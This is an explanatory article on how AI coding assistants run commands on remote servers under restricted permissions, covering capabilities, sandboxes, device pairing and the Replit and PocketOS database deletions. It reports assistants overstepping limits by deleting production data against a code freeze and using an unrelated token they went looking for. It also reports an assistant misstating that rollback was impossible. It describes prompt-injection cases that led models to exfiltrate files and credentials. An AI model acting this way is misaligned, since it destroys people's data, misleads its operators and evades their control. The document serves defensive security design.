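# How AI assistants can operate remote workstations and servers under restricted permissions

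## What remote control by an AI assistant involves

An AI assistant that can operate a computer consists of a large language model and a program around it called the harness. The model only produces text, which can include requests to use a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. The harness carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input. Developers let these assistants work on their own laptops and on remote machines, such as an office desktop, a rented server, or a rack of test machines. In remote orchestration, an assistant directs work on one or more machines other than the user's computer or the one running the model.

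The person in charge is often not watching. She may have typed one sentence into a phone and put it away. The assistant's abilities on the remote machine then matter a lot. It can usually do far more than she asked for, and most designs in this field try to narrow that gap.

### The parts, and the path of one request

An assistant usually connects to the remote machine through an intermediary, such as a gateway or a relay. A gateway is a controlling service that admits machines, applies policy and forwards requests to them. A relay only passes messages between two devices. Both devices connect outward to the relay, which helps because most firewalls block incoming connections. A node is a machine that a gateway has admitted, together with the local program that carries out requests on it. The node's operating system has final control over whether a program may open a given file.

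Suppose a team has a Linux build server, ci-3, that compiles and tests the team's code whenever someone changes it. Its disk is full, and every build now fails. The build software runs under an account named "build", which owns a cache of compiled files that the next build can recreate and an irreplaceable archive of past releases. The account can also read a deployment key, the secret that ci-3 uses to copy finished software to the company's public servers. It can restart the build service but cannot delete the system's logs. The developer responsible is away from her desk, and she asks the assistant to free some space on ci-3 and restart the build service.

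With a gateway in place, one request travels like this:

1. The developer's message reaches the harness, which passes it to the model along with a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool request, say to list the largest directories on ci-3.
3. The harness sends the request to the gateway, which checks whether this assistant may do this on this machine.
4. The local program on ci-3 receives the request, applies its own rules and starts a process.
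5. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the process's rights whenever it tries to open or delete a file.
6. The output travels back the same way and becomes more text for the model, which proposes the next step.

A job like this one takes several rounds. At steps 3, 4 and 5, something other than the model can stop a request. Step 6 matters because it puts the output, including any text a stranger wrote, in the model's context alongside the developer's instructions.

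The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems such as files, databases and other programs. The application runs a separate client for each server it connects to, and each server offers the model a set of tools.

MCP leaves most of the policing to whoever builds the application. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host application enforces security policy and consent. The specification's page on tools, from the Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it prescribes no particular way of asking. An MCP server can offer a tool that reports free disk space, or a tool that runs any command it receives, and both are valid MCP. (The documents also use "capability" for a feature that a program supports. That has nothing to do with the security sense of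 the word, which comes up below.)

### What a shell can do

A shell is a program that reads a line of text, starts the programs named in it and prints their output. SSH (Secure Shell) is the usual way to open a shell on a remote machine over an encrypted connection. The encryption protects the connection from eavesdroppers but doesn't limit which commands the connected person or program can send.

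Every Linux process carries numbers that identify a user and one or more groups. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a process that starts another passes on copies of these numbers. The kernel uses them to decide what the new process may access. So a command the assistant types into a shell belonging to the user "build" has that user's rights, as does any program the command starts. The kernel has no information about why anyone ran the command. A few programs, such as sudo, are designed to start others with higher rights, so commands run from the shell can gain those rights if an administrator has allowed it.

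Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, a study of coding assistants, list what an unrestricted command can do with the user's privileges: reach the network, read secrets, rewrite the history of a code repository, install packages. On ci-3 an open SSH session would let the assistant free space and restart the service. It would also let it do the following:

- delete the release archive
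- print the deployment key, or send it to any address that ci-3 can reach
- use the key to log in to the public servers
- change the build scripts, so that the next release contains code nobody reviewed
- leave behind a scheduled job that goes on running after the session closes

The first of these can happen without anyone intending harm. If the archive is the largest item on the disk, deleting it is the fastest way to free space, and it satisfies the developer's request as literally worded.

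### Four terms from computer security

Ambient authority, a term security researchers used decades before language models, is the power a program has merely because of the account it runs under. If that account can read both a deployment key and a list of build errors, a command that prints files will print either one when given only the file's name.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights its job requires. A tool that reports disk usage needs to read file sizes but does not need to delete anything. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, cites GitHub as a production example. GitHub's automated workflows run a read-only MCP server, and a separate job with its own permissions handles writes. A list at the gateway determines which tools the assistant can see.

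A capability is a specific grant to perform a given kind of action on a given resource, such as "delete files in the build cache on ci-3". Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. An access list, by contrast, is attached to the resource and names the users who may access it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argued that the two differ in substance because systems built on access lists in practice assign rights by user account, so a careful program and a careless one under the same account have the same rights. A program in such a system can also name a resource without having any right to it, whereas a capability both identifies the resource and authorises access to it.

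The fourth term, the confused deputy, shows most clearly why that matters. It comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a story, "nearly true" by his own account, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

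Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. It had authority from both the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, but it could not indicate which authority it was using for a particular write. His remedy was to give the compiler one capability for the statistics file and have the customer supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file then could not supply a capability for it.

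An assistant with a shell is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. Bouras and colleagues describe the harness as having the user's privileges while the model chooses the names those privileges act on. Their remedy differs from Hardy's in that the model still requests files by name, and the harness checks each request against a table of grants that the model can't read or change. Most so-called capabilities in assistant software work roughly this way.

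### Three ways it goes wrong

The assistant may make a mistake even when no attacker is involved and an authorized person sends the request over a secure connection. It might delete an archive because it is large, mistype a path, or restart the wrong service.

The assistant may also be misled by prompt injection, which is text in the material it reads that it mistakes for an instruction. Suppose the assistant opens a build log on ci-3 to find out what filled the disk, and an outside contributor's test has printed a line there saying that recovery requires uploading the deployment key to a support address. The model receives that line as text, just as it received the developer's message. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason. SQL injection, an older attack, smuggles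 commands into a database through a form field, and programmers can stop it by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's author as saying that the attack may therefore never be fully preventable.

Bouras and colleagues measured how often such an instruction takes effect. They planted one in the files or test output that a coding assistant would read while repairing a small bug, and checked the disk for traces of the planted action. With ambient authority, the action ran in 47 of 75 attempts. When each part of the assistant had only the capabilities for its own share of the repair, the action ran in 3 of 75. The model still proposed the action in 34 of those 75 restricted runs, so the restrictions worked mostly by blocking what it proposed. The restricted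 version finished 68 repairs, compared with 72 with ambient authority, and took about twice as long on average. The test covered five small Python projects and a single model, so the rates are weak evidence about other assistants.

The third possibility is that a stranger gains control of the channel, for example by stealing a phone or copying an access token. The model may still work as intended, since it is following instructions that appear to come from the owner. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock points out that accounts for automated software often come with long-lived keys, which remain in logs and memory after the work is done. He proposes credentials that expire with the task and work only with a second key, which the harness keeps and the model never receives.

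Pairing a machine with its controller, asking a person to approve requests, and keeping a log are safeguards that can't replace one another. Good pairing keeps strangers out, but it doesn't stop a harmful request that the assistant makes after reading a poisoned build log, because that request comes from the right assistant over the right connection. Limits on what the assistant can do are useful because they apply whatever the reason for the bad request.

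### How layers of policy combine

Several layers usually have a say over the same action, and an action goes ahead only if all of them permit it. The assistant's effective authority is therefore an intersection of sets:

effective authority = account rights ∩ granted capabilities ∩ gateway policy ∩ node policy

Silverlock uses a rule of this form. When a task starts, his design keeps only the permissions that appear in an approved template for that type of task and that both the person and the assistant's own service hold. It then applies the data owner's policies. The result is the most the assistant may do at any point in the run.

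Here is the calculation for four actions on ci-3. The grant is meant for disk cleaning and includes the system logs. The gateway's loose policy for build servers allows all four actions. The node's own rules forbid access to keys.

| Action on ci-3 | Account | Grant | Gateway | Node | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete cached build files | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Restart the build service | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
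| Read the deployment key | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Delete system logs | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The assistant cannot delete system logs, even though three layers permit it, because the account lacks permission. Both the grant and the node's rule block access to the deployment key, so if somebody widens the grant by mistake, the node's rule still protects the key. An action must be permitted by every layer, so a fifth layer could shorten the list of permitted actions but never lengthen it. An added restriction can also stop the assistant from finishing a job. If an administrator adds a rule against restarting services during working hours, the assistant can clear the disk during those hours but cannot complete the job by restarting the service.

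The sets can also change over time. In Silverlock's design, they only shrink while a task runs. In his example, a bookkeeping assistant loses access to an outside support desk as soon as it has fetched a confidential report. If it later reads a planted memo with instructions to send account records to that desk, the harness blocks the request, which it would have allowed at the start. Bouras and colleagues allow the set of grants to grow, since a person may approve one further capability during a task. The other layers still apply to that capability.

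An arrangement with several layers of restrictions can look stronger than it is. A layer that permits "run any shell command" restricts nothing, and if the grant, the gateway and the node all permit it, the assistant can do everything the account can. A list of forbidden commands may also restrict very little. Bouras and colleagues tested a list that blocked familiar hazards such as deleting whole directories or reading SSH keys, and the planted action ran in 46 of 75 attempts, compared with 47 with no list. The planted actions were ordinary project work that nobody had thought to forbid.

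The rule also applies to each action separately. Permission to read one file and permission to write another can together allow a leak, even if each is harmless alone. A permitted command may also run other code. For example, a test runner executes whatever the project's tests contain, with the account's full rights unless a sandbox restricts it.

Finally, the intersection applies only to requests that pass through every layer. Suppose ci-3 still accepts SSH logins and the assistant can read a working key for the "build" account. Logging in with that key bypasses the grant, the gateway and the node policy. Only the first column of the table then applies, so the assistant can read the deployment key again.

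## Unrestricted terminal access, on live and on disposable machines

Many developers give an assistant a shell limited only by the account's permissions. In two well-documented cases, one in 2025 and one in 2026, an assistant with this kind of access deleted a live production database. Other developers give the assistant an equally unrestricted shell, but on a disposable machine.

### Replit, July 2025

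Replit's website lets people build an app by describing it to an assistant, which writes and runs the code and manages the database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit to build an app for SaaStr, the software business community he founded.

The assistant could write to the app's database, and the app had only one. SaaStr concedes in its account of the incident that the team had never suspected this. In a later announcement carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit wrote that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data.

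By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. He repeatedly told the assistant about the freeze, eleven times in capital letters. Then some database queries came back empty, and the assistant ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the assistant said it had "panicked", according to his screenshots quoted in SFist (2025). A model's explanation of its own behavior is more generated text, so nobody really knows why it issued those commands. The database accepted them because the session had permission to run them.

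The assistant then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin nearly gave up on the data as a result. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually, and SaaStr later explained that the assistant had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the assistant had deleted production data and called it unacceptable. The Stack (2025) was more critical of Lemkin, objecting that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" overstated what was a quickly built test project, and that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature. These are fair points about how much harm was done and who should have read the manual, but the main fault was still that a development session could write to live records.

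Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced three changes: separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the assistant can discuss a plan but not carry it out. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separate databases as initially a beta release. According to Replit's documentation, the assistant now cannot modify the production database. It reads live data from a replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. But if the assistant removes a column from the development database, publishing the app still removes it from the production database. Replit's publishing screen flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user to approve them, so this protection depends on the user reading the screen.

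A development login without write access to the live database would have prevented the loss. The freeze could not prevent it because it existed only as text in the model's input, and no program checked the assistant's commands against it. SaaStr doubts that the new planning mode solves this, since a user who wants a freeze still has to keep the assistant in that mode.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, which hosts servers and databases for other businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account.

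The assistant was Cursor, a coding program, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane had it working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. By his account and Railway's, this is what followed:

1. The assistant ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked for this.
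3. It searched for an API token, a secret string that a program sends along with a request to prove it may make it. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services.
4. It sent Railway one request, with that token and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway's system checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database.

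Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The assistant later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation deserves the same caution as the one Lemkin got, though it fits the sequence of events.

The loss looked severe at first, because the volume's backups had apparently been lost with it and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were still paying through the billing service but were missing from the restored database.

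Railway then recovered the data. Crane publicly confirmed the recovery on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had everything back. The harm was therefore limited to a weekend of serious disruption for a small company and its customers, much less than the early headlines reported.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so each one was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed. An account token gives access to everything in the customer's account, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project or a single environment inside it. Outside apps can also request specific permissions from the user. PocketOS had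 an account token. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice clear and made the broadest kind the easiest to get.

The two accounts differ less than they appear to. Apart from the permissions for outside apps, the kinds of token Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects they can access, and he does not describe any difference in what they can do there. If there is none, a project token for managing the production service's web addresses could also have deleted the production volume, and choosing a narrower kind would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

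They also disagree about backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation to show that deleting a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps additional off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer asks for them, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. The recovery supports Railway on whether the data survived. But Crane could hardly have known that, since for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell him whether it could restore anything.

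Crane blames Cursor too. The company advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and the assistant's instructions prohibited destructive, irreversible commands in Git, the version-control program, unless the user explicitly asked for them. He concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about the incident from Cursor or Anthropic.

Many commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, blamed Crane for leaving a powerful credential where the assistant could find it. Several also rejected his complaint that Railway never asked for confirmation. They argued that an assistant trying to delete a volume would answer yes, or send two requests if deletion required two. That objection holds for a confirmation sent through the same connection, but Crane proposed one that the assistant can't complete, such as a text message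 to the owner.

Railway's API, the interface that programs use, now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changes their mind, as its dashboard already did. The company has also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would review how customers create tokens.

Only a token limited to changing web addresses would have stopped the deletion, because Railway would then have refused the request at step 5. A 48-hour delay would have let the request through but kept the data recoverable. PocketOS knew what the token was for, but nothing in the token recorded it. This is the ambient authority problem again, with a token in place of a user account.

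### A machine nobody would miss

People who favor an unrestricted shell can answer both cases well by running the assistant on a machine that holds nothing of value. Programming work uses so many different commands that any list of permitted ones turns out to lack something. On a disposable machine, the assistant can install software, change system settings and start test servers without asking. Several assistants can work at once while their owner is away. If one of them wrecks the machine, the owner deletes it and makes another.

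Such a machine is usually a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own kernel and disk. A container, which is lighter, has its own view of files and the network but shares the kernel of its host, the computer it runs on. "Sandbox" is a looser word that covers both, as well as restrictions that an operating system places on a single program.

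One software developer runs a Linux virtual machine on an always-on desktop computer at home. He can connect to it by name over SSH from any of his devices, on any network, using Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network. The assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, run on the virtual machine, so they keep working when he closes his laptop. He has turned off their approval prompts and built-in restrictions, and he recommends giving their account sudo rights so that they can install what they need.

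He says this has worked out fine in practice, but doesn't claim it is safe. His files are well protected because he often copies his work to GitHub, a site that stores code. However, he also put his GitHub login on the virtual machine so that the assistants could submit changes, and with it they could delete his repositories or post in his name. Deleting the virtual machine would undo none of that. Some of his websites update automatically when a change enters the main copy of their code, so the assistants could also use the login to change live sites. He once told an assistant to submit a change and get it merged, meaning after a review, but the assistant merged it straight away.

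Assistants can also get out of the disposable virtual machine through Tailscale. The developer turned on its SSH service on all his machines, so an assistant with an unrestricted shell on the virtual machine can fetch files from his desktop and laptop, the computers he cares about. He could close this route by turning on the service only on the virtual machine. He could also give the assistants a GitHub token with fewer rights, but he has decided that this isn't yet worth the trouble.

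Docker, which makes container software, offers a ready-made alternative that gives each assistant a small virtual machine, called a sandbox. According to Docker's *Connect ChatGPT to a sandbox*, the developer runs one command in a project folder to create the sandbox, checks that SSH can reach it, and adds its name to the list of connections in the ChatGPT desktop app. She then selects the project folder inside the sandbox. Codex then runs its commands in the sandbox, and the app on her computer displays its work.

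If an assistant damages the software inside a Docker sandbox, the user can delete the sandbox and have nothing to repair on her own computer. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* says this about anything the assistant does wrong, which overstates the protection for her project. With the ordinary settings, Docker makes her real project folder available inside the sandbox, so a file that the assistant deletes there disappears from her computer too. An option described in webdevkb's *Docker Sandbox (SBX)*, a set of third-party notes, gives the assistant a separate copy of the code and leaves the original read-only.

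### What isolation limits

Isolation can limit which files the assistant reaches, which computers it contacts and which credentials it can read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that isolation works only if it limits both files and the network. An assistant with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, and if it can change any file, it can alter the system to remove the network limits.

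**Files.** A sandbox can hide most of the host's disk or make it read-only, which leaves any secrets there readable. Claude Code's sandbox stops the assistant from changing anything outside the project folder, but by default still lets it read files there. Had PocketOS used such a sandbox, the assistant could still have found the token. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, is stricter. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside that machine. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow the assistant to change files in it but not delete them.

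**Network.** Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that every ordinary outgoing connection from a Docker sandbox passes through a program on the host, which checks the destination against a list. Sandboxes cannot contact one another directly. Docker warns that the default list allows whole families of addresses, including all those ending in googleapis.com, which cover far more than AI services.

Even a short list of approved addresses can let data out. Claude Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's own servers for the product to work. An outside security researcher put a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to another Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network check allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now also checks for the session's own key, and its engineers came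 to treat approving an address as allowing every function available there. Similarly, a list that included Railway so that the assistant could deploy software would also have let it delete the volume.

**Credentials.** Docker keeps the keys for AI services outside the sandbox. The assistant sends its request without a key, and the program on the host adds one before forwarding it. The assistant never sees the key, so it cannot copy or leak it, but it can still use whatever the key permits. If a company set up a Railway account token this way, the program on the host would add the token to the request to delete the volume, and the request would still be valid when it reached Railway.

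Anthropic's online version of Claude Code goes further by keeping the user's GitHub credentials in a separate service, which adds them to a push only after checking that the code is going to the agreed branch. The developer with the home machine could use a similar service so that his assistants could still submit work without holding a login that can delete a repository.

An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 also shows why these limits need to exist outside the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the actual user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. A boundary that hid the file or blocked the address would have stopped the transfer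 regardless of what the model decided. The exercise tested a single prompt, so the result is not a general failure rate, but it does show that the model's judgment is a poor last line of defense when the user has been fooled.

None of these boundaries limits access that the owner deliberately gives the assistant. If she gives a sandboxed assistant the password to the production database, the sandbox protects her laptop but not the database. Replit's assistant ran on Replit's servers, separate from Lemkin's computer, but this didn't protect the records in the shared database.

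### How far sandboxing cuts permission prompts

Besides improving safety, isolation spares people from constant interruptions and from approving requests without reading them because there are so many. On October 20, 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% "in our internal usage". Anthropic repeated the figure in 2026 and described the settings behind it. The assistant could read files, write inside the project folder and run commands there, but had no network access by default.

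Anthropic did not publish the number of employees, the period, or how it estimated the prompts that would have appeared without the sandbox. Its staff may also do different work from other users. An assistant that constantly contacts outside servers would hit the network limit more often and produce more prompts.

Anthropic's figure is believable for ordinary programming, where most commands affect only the project folder. But it measures the reduction in permission prompts, and a sandbox that allowed everything would eliminate them all. The reduction is reassuring only if the sandbox's boundary is in the right place, and the figure doesn't measure whether it is.

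### The full disk on ci-3

The build server ci-3 is a live machine, and the developers need it back today. An unrestricted shell there would put the assistant in roughly the same position as at PocketOS, with a problem to fix, a powerful credential in a readable file, and a large deletion that seems to solve it.

Moving the assistant to a disposable machine protects the developer's laptop, but ci-3 remains just as exposed if the disposable machine has an SSH key for the "build" account. Isolation helps only if it separates the assistant from the release archive and the deployment key, and there are two practical ways to do that.

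An administrator could copy ci-3 to a temporary virtual machine, leaving out the deployment key and any other secrets. The assistant could investigate there with an unrestricted shell, try out a cleanup and check that the build still runs. If it deleted the archive, the original would still be on ci-3. The live disk would remain full until somebody ran the tested cleanup there.

The administrator could instead start a container on ci-3 that can access only the build cache and has no network access. The assistant would have an unrestricted shell inside the container and could delete any or all of the cache, but it could not restart the build service, which runs outside the container.

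| Action | Free shell on ci-3 | Temporary copy, no key | Container with the cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what fills the disk | yes | yes | only within the cache |
| Free space on the live disk | yes | no | yes |
| Restart the live build service | yes | no | no |
| Delete the only release archive | yes | no | no |
| Log in to the public servers | yes | no | no |

The container comes closest to completing the job, but it works only if the cache filled the disk. If something else did, the assistant can report that the cache is small, and someone with wider access has to look further. The restart needs a separate permission in either case. The administrator could grant it by letting the assistant reach the service manager from inside the container, but general access to the service manager may also let the assistant stop other services or start new ones outside the container.

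Railway's remedy of delayed deletion suits this job poorly. If ci-3 kept deleted files on the same disk for 48 hours, the disk would stay full and the builds would keep failing during that time. The team could move the files to another disk or exempt the replaceable cache from the delay. A second copy of the release archive on another machine would be better still, because the team could restore the archive in an afternoon if the original were deleted, instead of losing the company's release history. However, restoring ci-3 from a backup would not reverse any changes the assistant had made to the public servers with the deployment key.

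## OpenClaw: admitting a machine

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own hardware and talk to through a web page, a phone app or a messaging service such as Telegram. Its nodes can be phones, Macs or servers without a screen. Each node offers the gateway a list of commands, such as listing a directory or running a program.

At PocketOS, one valid token was enough both to connect and to delete a volume. OpenClaw requires separate approvals for connecting a machine and using its commands. According to *Node pairing*, device pairing determines whether a machine may connect as a node, and a second approval determines which of its commands the gateway may use. Before version 2026.3.31, pairing alone made the commands available.

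### What pairing has to establish

Two devices that have never communicated can't recognize each other. If they simply exchange keys over a network, someone who controls part of that network can give each of them his own key instead. He can then read and change their messages as he passes them along.

*The Resurrecting Duckling* (Stajano and Anderson, 1999) proposed a well-known model of pairing for small wireless devices. A newly hatched duckling takes the first moving thing it sees for its mother. Similarly, as the journalist Rachel Chalmers described the model, a new device obeys the first controller that exchanges a cryptographic key with it. An owner who loses her remote control should be able to disable it and have her television obey a new one. The duckling is "resurrecting" because a device can have several owners, one after another. Stajano's follow-up paper, *The Resurrecting Duckling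 - what next?*, described the original problem as forming such a temporary bond when no online server is available to vouch for either side.

A new device is most vulnerable during its first exchange, because it will accept an attacker as its controller if the attacker reaches it first. Pairing designs therefore protect that exchange with a second channel that an attacker on the network can't alter. One example is a QR code, which a camera reads from a screen. The code can carry a long secret and a fingerprint of the controller's key, which is a short value computed from the key that identifies it. The controller uses the secret to check that the new device read the code, and the device uses the fingerprint to check that it has reached the right controller.

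When neither device can scan the other, people can compare short codes. Each device computes a code from the keys it has received and displays it. If an attacker has swapped the keys, the two codes will almost certainly differ. Six digits allow 1,000,000 codes, so a single guess matches with probability

1 / 10⁶ = 0.0001%

With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.01%. These figures hold only if the attacker gets one guess per attempt. If he can see the code he needs before choosing his key, he can generate keys until one produces it. This takes about a million tries on average, which a computer can do quickly. Sound protocols prevent this search by making each side commit to its values before it learns the other's.

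A matching code rules out someone intercepting the connection, but it doesn't identify whose device is at the other end. A stranger connecting his own device will see the correct code on his screen and can read it out to the user.

### From setup link to credential

OpenClaw's usual way to add a server starts with a link.

1. The administrator opens the gateway's Devices page and copies a ready-made command containing a setup link.
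2. She runs the command on the new machine. The link holds the gateway's address and a single-use token that expires after ten minutes. If the gateway serves its own TLS certificate, the file that identifies it on an encrypted connection, the link also holds a pin, which is a fingerprint of that certificate.
3. The new machine has its own key pair. Its device ID is a fingerprint of the public key. *Ed25519 Device Authentication*, a third-party guide to the source code, identifies the signature scheme as Ed25519 and the fingerprint as a SHA-256 hash.
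4. The gateway sends a nonce, a value meant for this one connection, and the machine signs it with its private key. A recording of an earlier connection is therefore useless to an eavesdropper.
5. The gateway admits the machine and issues a device token tied to that device and its role. The machine stores this token for later connections.

The link works as the second channel, and it is only as safe as the way the administrator transfers it. An eavesdropper can't read it if she pastes it into an SSH session on ci-3, but if she posts it in a team chat, the first person to use it within ten minutes can admit a machine of his own.

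A machine can also request admission without a link if it passes the gateway's ordinary connection check, for example with the shared gateway password. The request waits for an administrator and expires after five minutes. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, if the device retries with a different key or role, the gateway replaces the pending request with a new one under a new number. An administrator who has read one request therefore can't accidentally approve another key under the same number.

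### Approving a stranger's machine

Cryptography protects the administrator from someone who interferes with the connection. It does much less when someone persuades her to approve the wrong thing.

*Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, 2026) covers systems in which a person uses one device to authorize another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published this guidance in August 2026. In these systems, no technical mechanism ties the QR code or PIN to the place where the user sees it, so the user has to judge whether the request is genuine.

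One of their examples fits OpenClaw closely. An attacker writes to a company's employees, claiming to be a technology provider investigating a security breach, and asks for the QR code that adds a new device to the network. An employee logs in, creates the code and sends it, and the attacker uses it to join the network with his own device. Two-factor login doesn't prevent this, because the employee is the one logging in.

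An OpenClaw administrator could send a setup link to a stranger in the same way. The stranger's machine would become a node, so the assistant might send it work, and whatever it returned would enter the model's context. A setup code for a phone is more dangerous because, by default, OpenClaw gives a phone that pairs over a secure connection administrator rights over the gateway as well as a node's role. It also admits its official apps automatically. OpenClaw advises treating a valid code like a password, which if anything understates the risk, since most passwords don't create an administrator. The administrator can choose a limited code instead.

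In another of the IETF examples, an attacker triggers repeated requests at night until a sleepy administrator approves one to stop the notifications. OpenClaw's Mac app has some protection against hasty approval. It shows each request's name, platform, source address and requested access, and highlights the ability to run system commands. Pressing Return alone does not approve a request, and "Approve All" covers only the requests on screen. But the requesting machine supplies its own name, so a stranger can name his laptop ci-3.

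Kasselman and colleagues list many countermeasures, and admit the limits of each:

- Single-use codes stop an attacker from sending the same code to thousands of people, but one victim may be all he needs.
- Short lifetimes help less when the attacker requests a code only after the victim has clicked his link.
- A check that the two devices are close together, for instance over Bluetooth, is one of the better defenses. It doesn't suit a server in a data center whose administrator is at home.
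- User education reduces the risk, but a careful fake can look exactly like a real request even to a trained person.

For a server, the best check is to compare the device ID in the request with the one on the machine. The administrator can log in to ci-3 over an SSH connection she has already verified and run the OpenClaw command that prints the node's identity. Few people will do this every time, which is a good reason to let software do it.

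### The second approval: which commands

After admission, the node sends the gateway its list of commands. None of them works until an operator approves the list. An operator, in OpenClaw, is a person or program that controls the gateway, and each one holds particular rights. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* sets out which of them an approver needs:

| What is on the node's list | Rights the approver needs |
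|---|---|
| No commands | pairing |
| Ordinary commands | pairing and write |
| Running programs, listing directories, controlling a browser or changing approval rules | pairing and administrator |

Admitting the device also requires administrator rights. A team member with only the pairing right can manage harmless devices but can't make a machine available for running programs, because that would give the gateway a power she doesn't have.

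OpenClaw did not always enforce these rules correctly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, someone with only the pairing right in versions before 2026.3.22 could approve a device for broader rights than her own, including administrator rights, and so run code on the nodes. The entry rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026) describes a second flaw, in which the gateway let someone with only the write right approve command lists, even for nodes that could run programs. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this, according to OSV's *GHSA-67mf-f936-ppxf*. A team that relies on separate rights for different colleagues should therefore check which version it runs.

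A machine can only make available the commands on its approved list. Suppose ci-3 at first offers only directory listing, and a software update adds the ability to run programs. The gateway stores a new pending request for the longer list, and the added command can't be used until somebody approves that request. Directory listing continues to work in the meantime, provided that ci-3 still offers it and the gateway's policy still allows it.

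Without this rule, anyone who could change the program on ci-3 could also expand what the assistant may do there. Suspending the whole list after any change would be safer in theory, but a routine update would then cause an outage, and an administrator hurrying to fix a build server is likely to approve whatever list restores it.

Requests to approve a command list survive restarts and can wait for days instead of expiring after five minutes. This seems reasonable, because the machine is already known and a pending request grants nothing. The gateway also discards any command sent before approval, so approving a list never triggers a backlog of old commands.

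### When the gateway approves by itself

An administrator may never see either request. OpenClaw describes three automatic routes for new nodes, and two of them are on by default.

| Route | What it proves | On by default? | Approves the first command list too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine | The connection starts on the gateway's own machine or arrives through an SSH tunnel to it | yes | yes, except for browsers |
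| SSH check | The gateway can log in to the machine, and the machine holds the key in the request | yes | yes |
| Trusted address range | The connection comes from a listed network address | no | no |

OpenClaw can pair a device without a prompt when the connection comes from the gateway's own machine. Its reasoning is that anyone with an ordinary login there can already read the shared gateway password, so a prompt would protect nothing. That is sound for a personal computer with one user, but not for a Mac that several people share or for SSH keys that permit tunnels but no shell. OpenClaw names both exceptions and offers a setting that turns this route off. A third case is an assistant with an unrestricted shell on the gateway's machine. It also connects from that machine, so it may be able to pair devices without anyone noticing.

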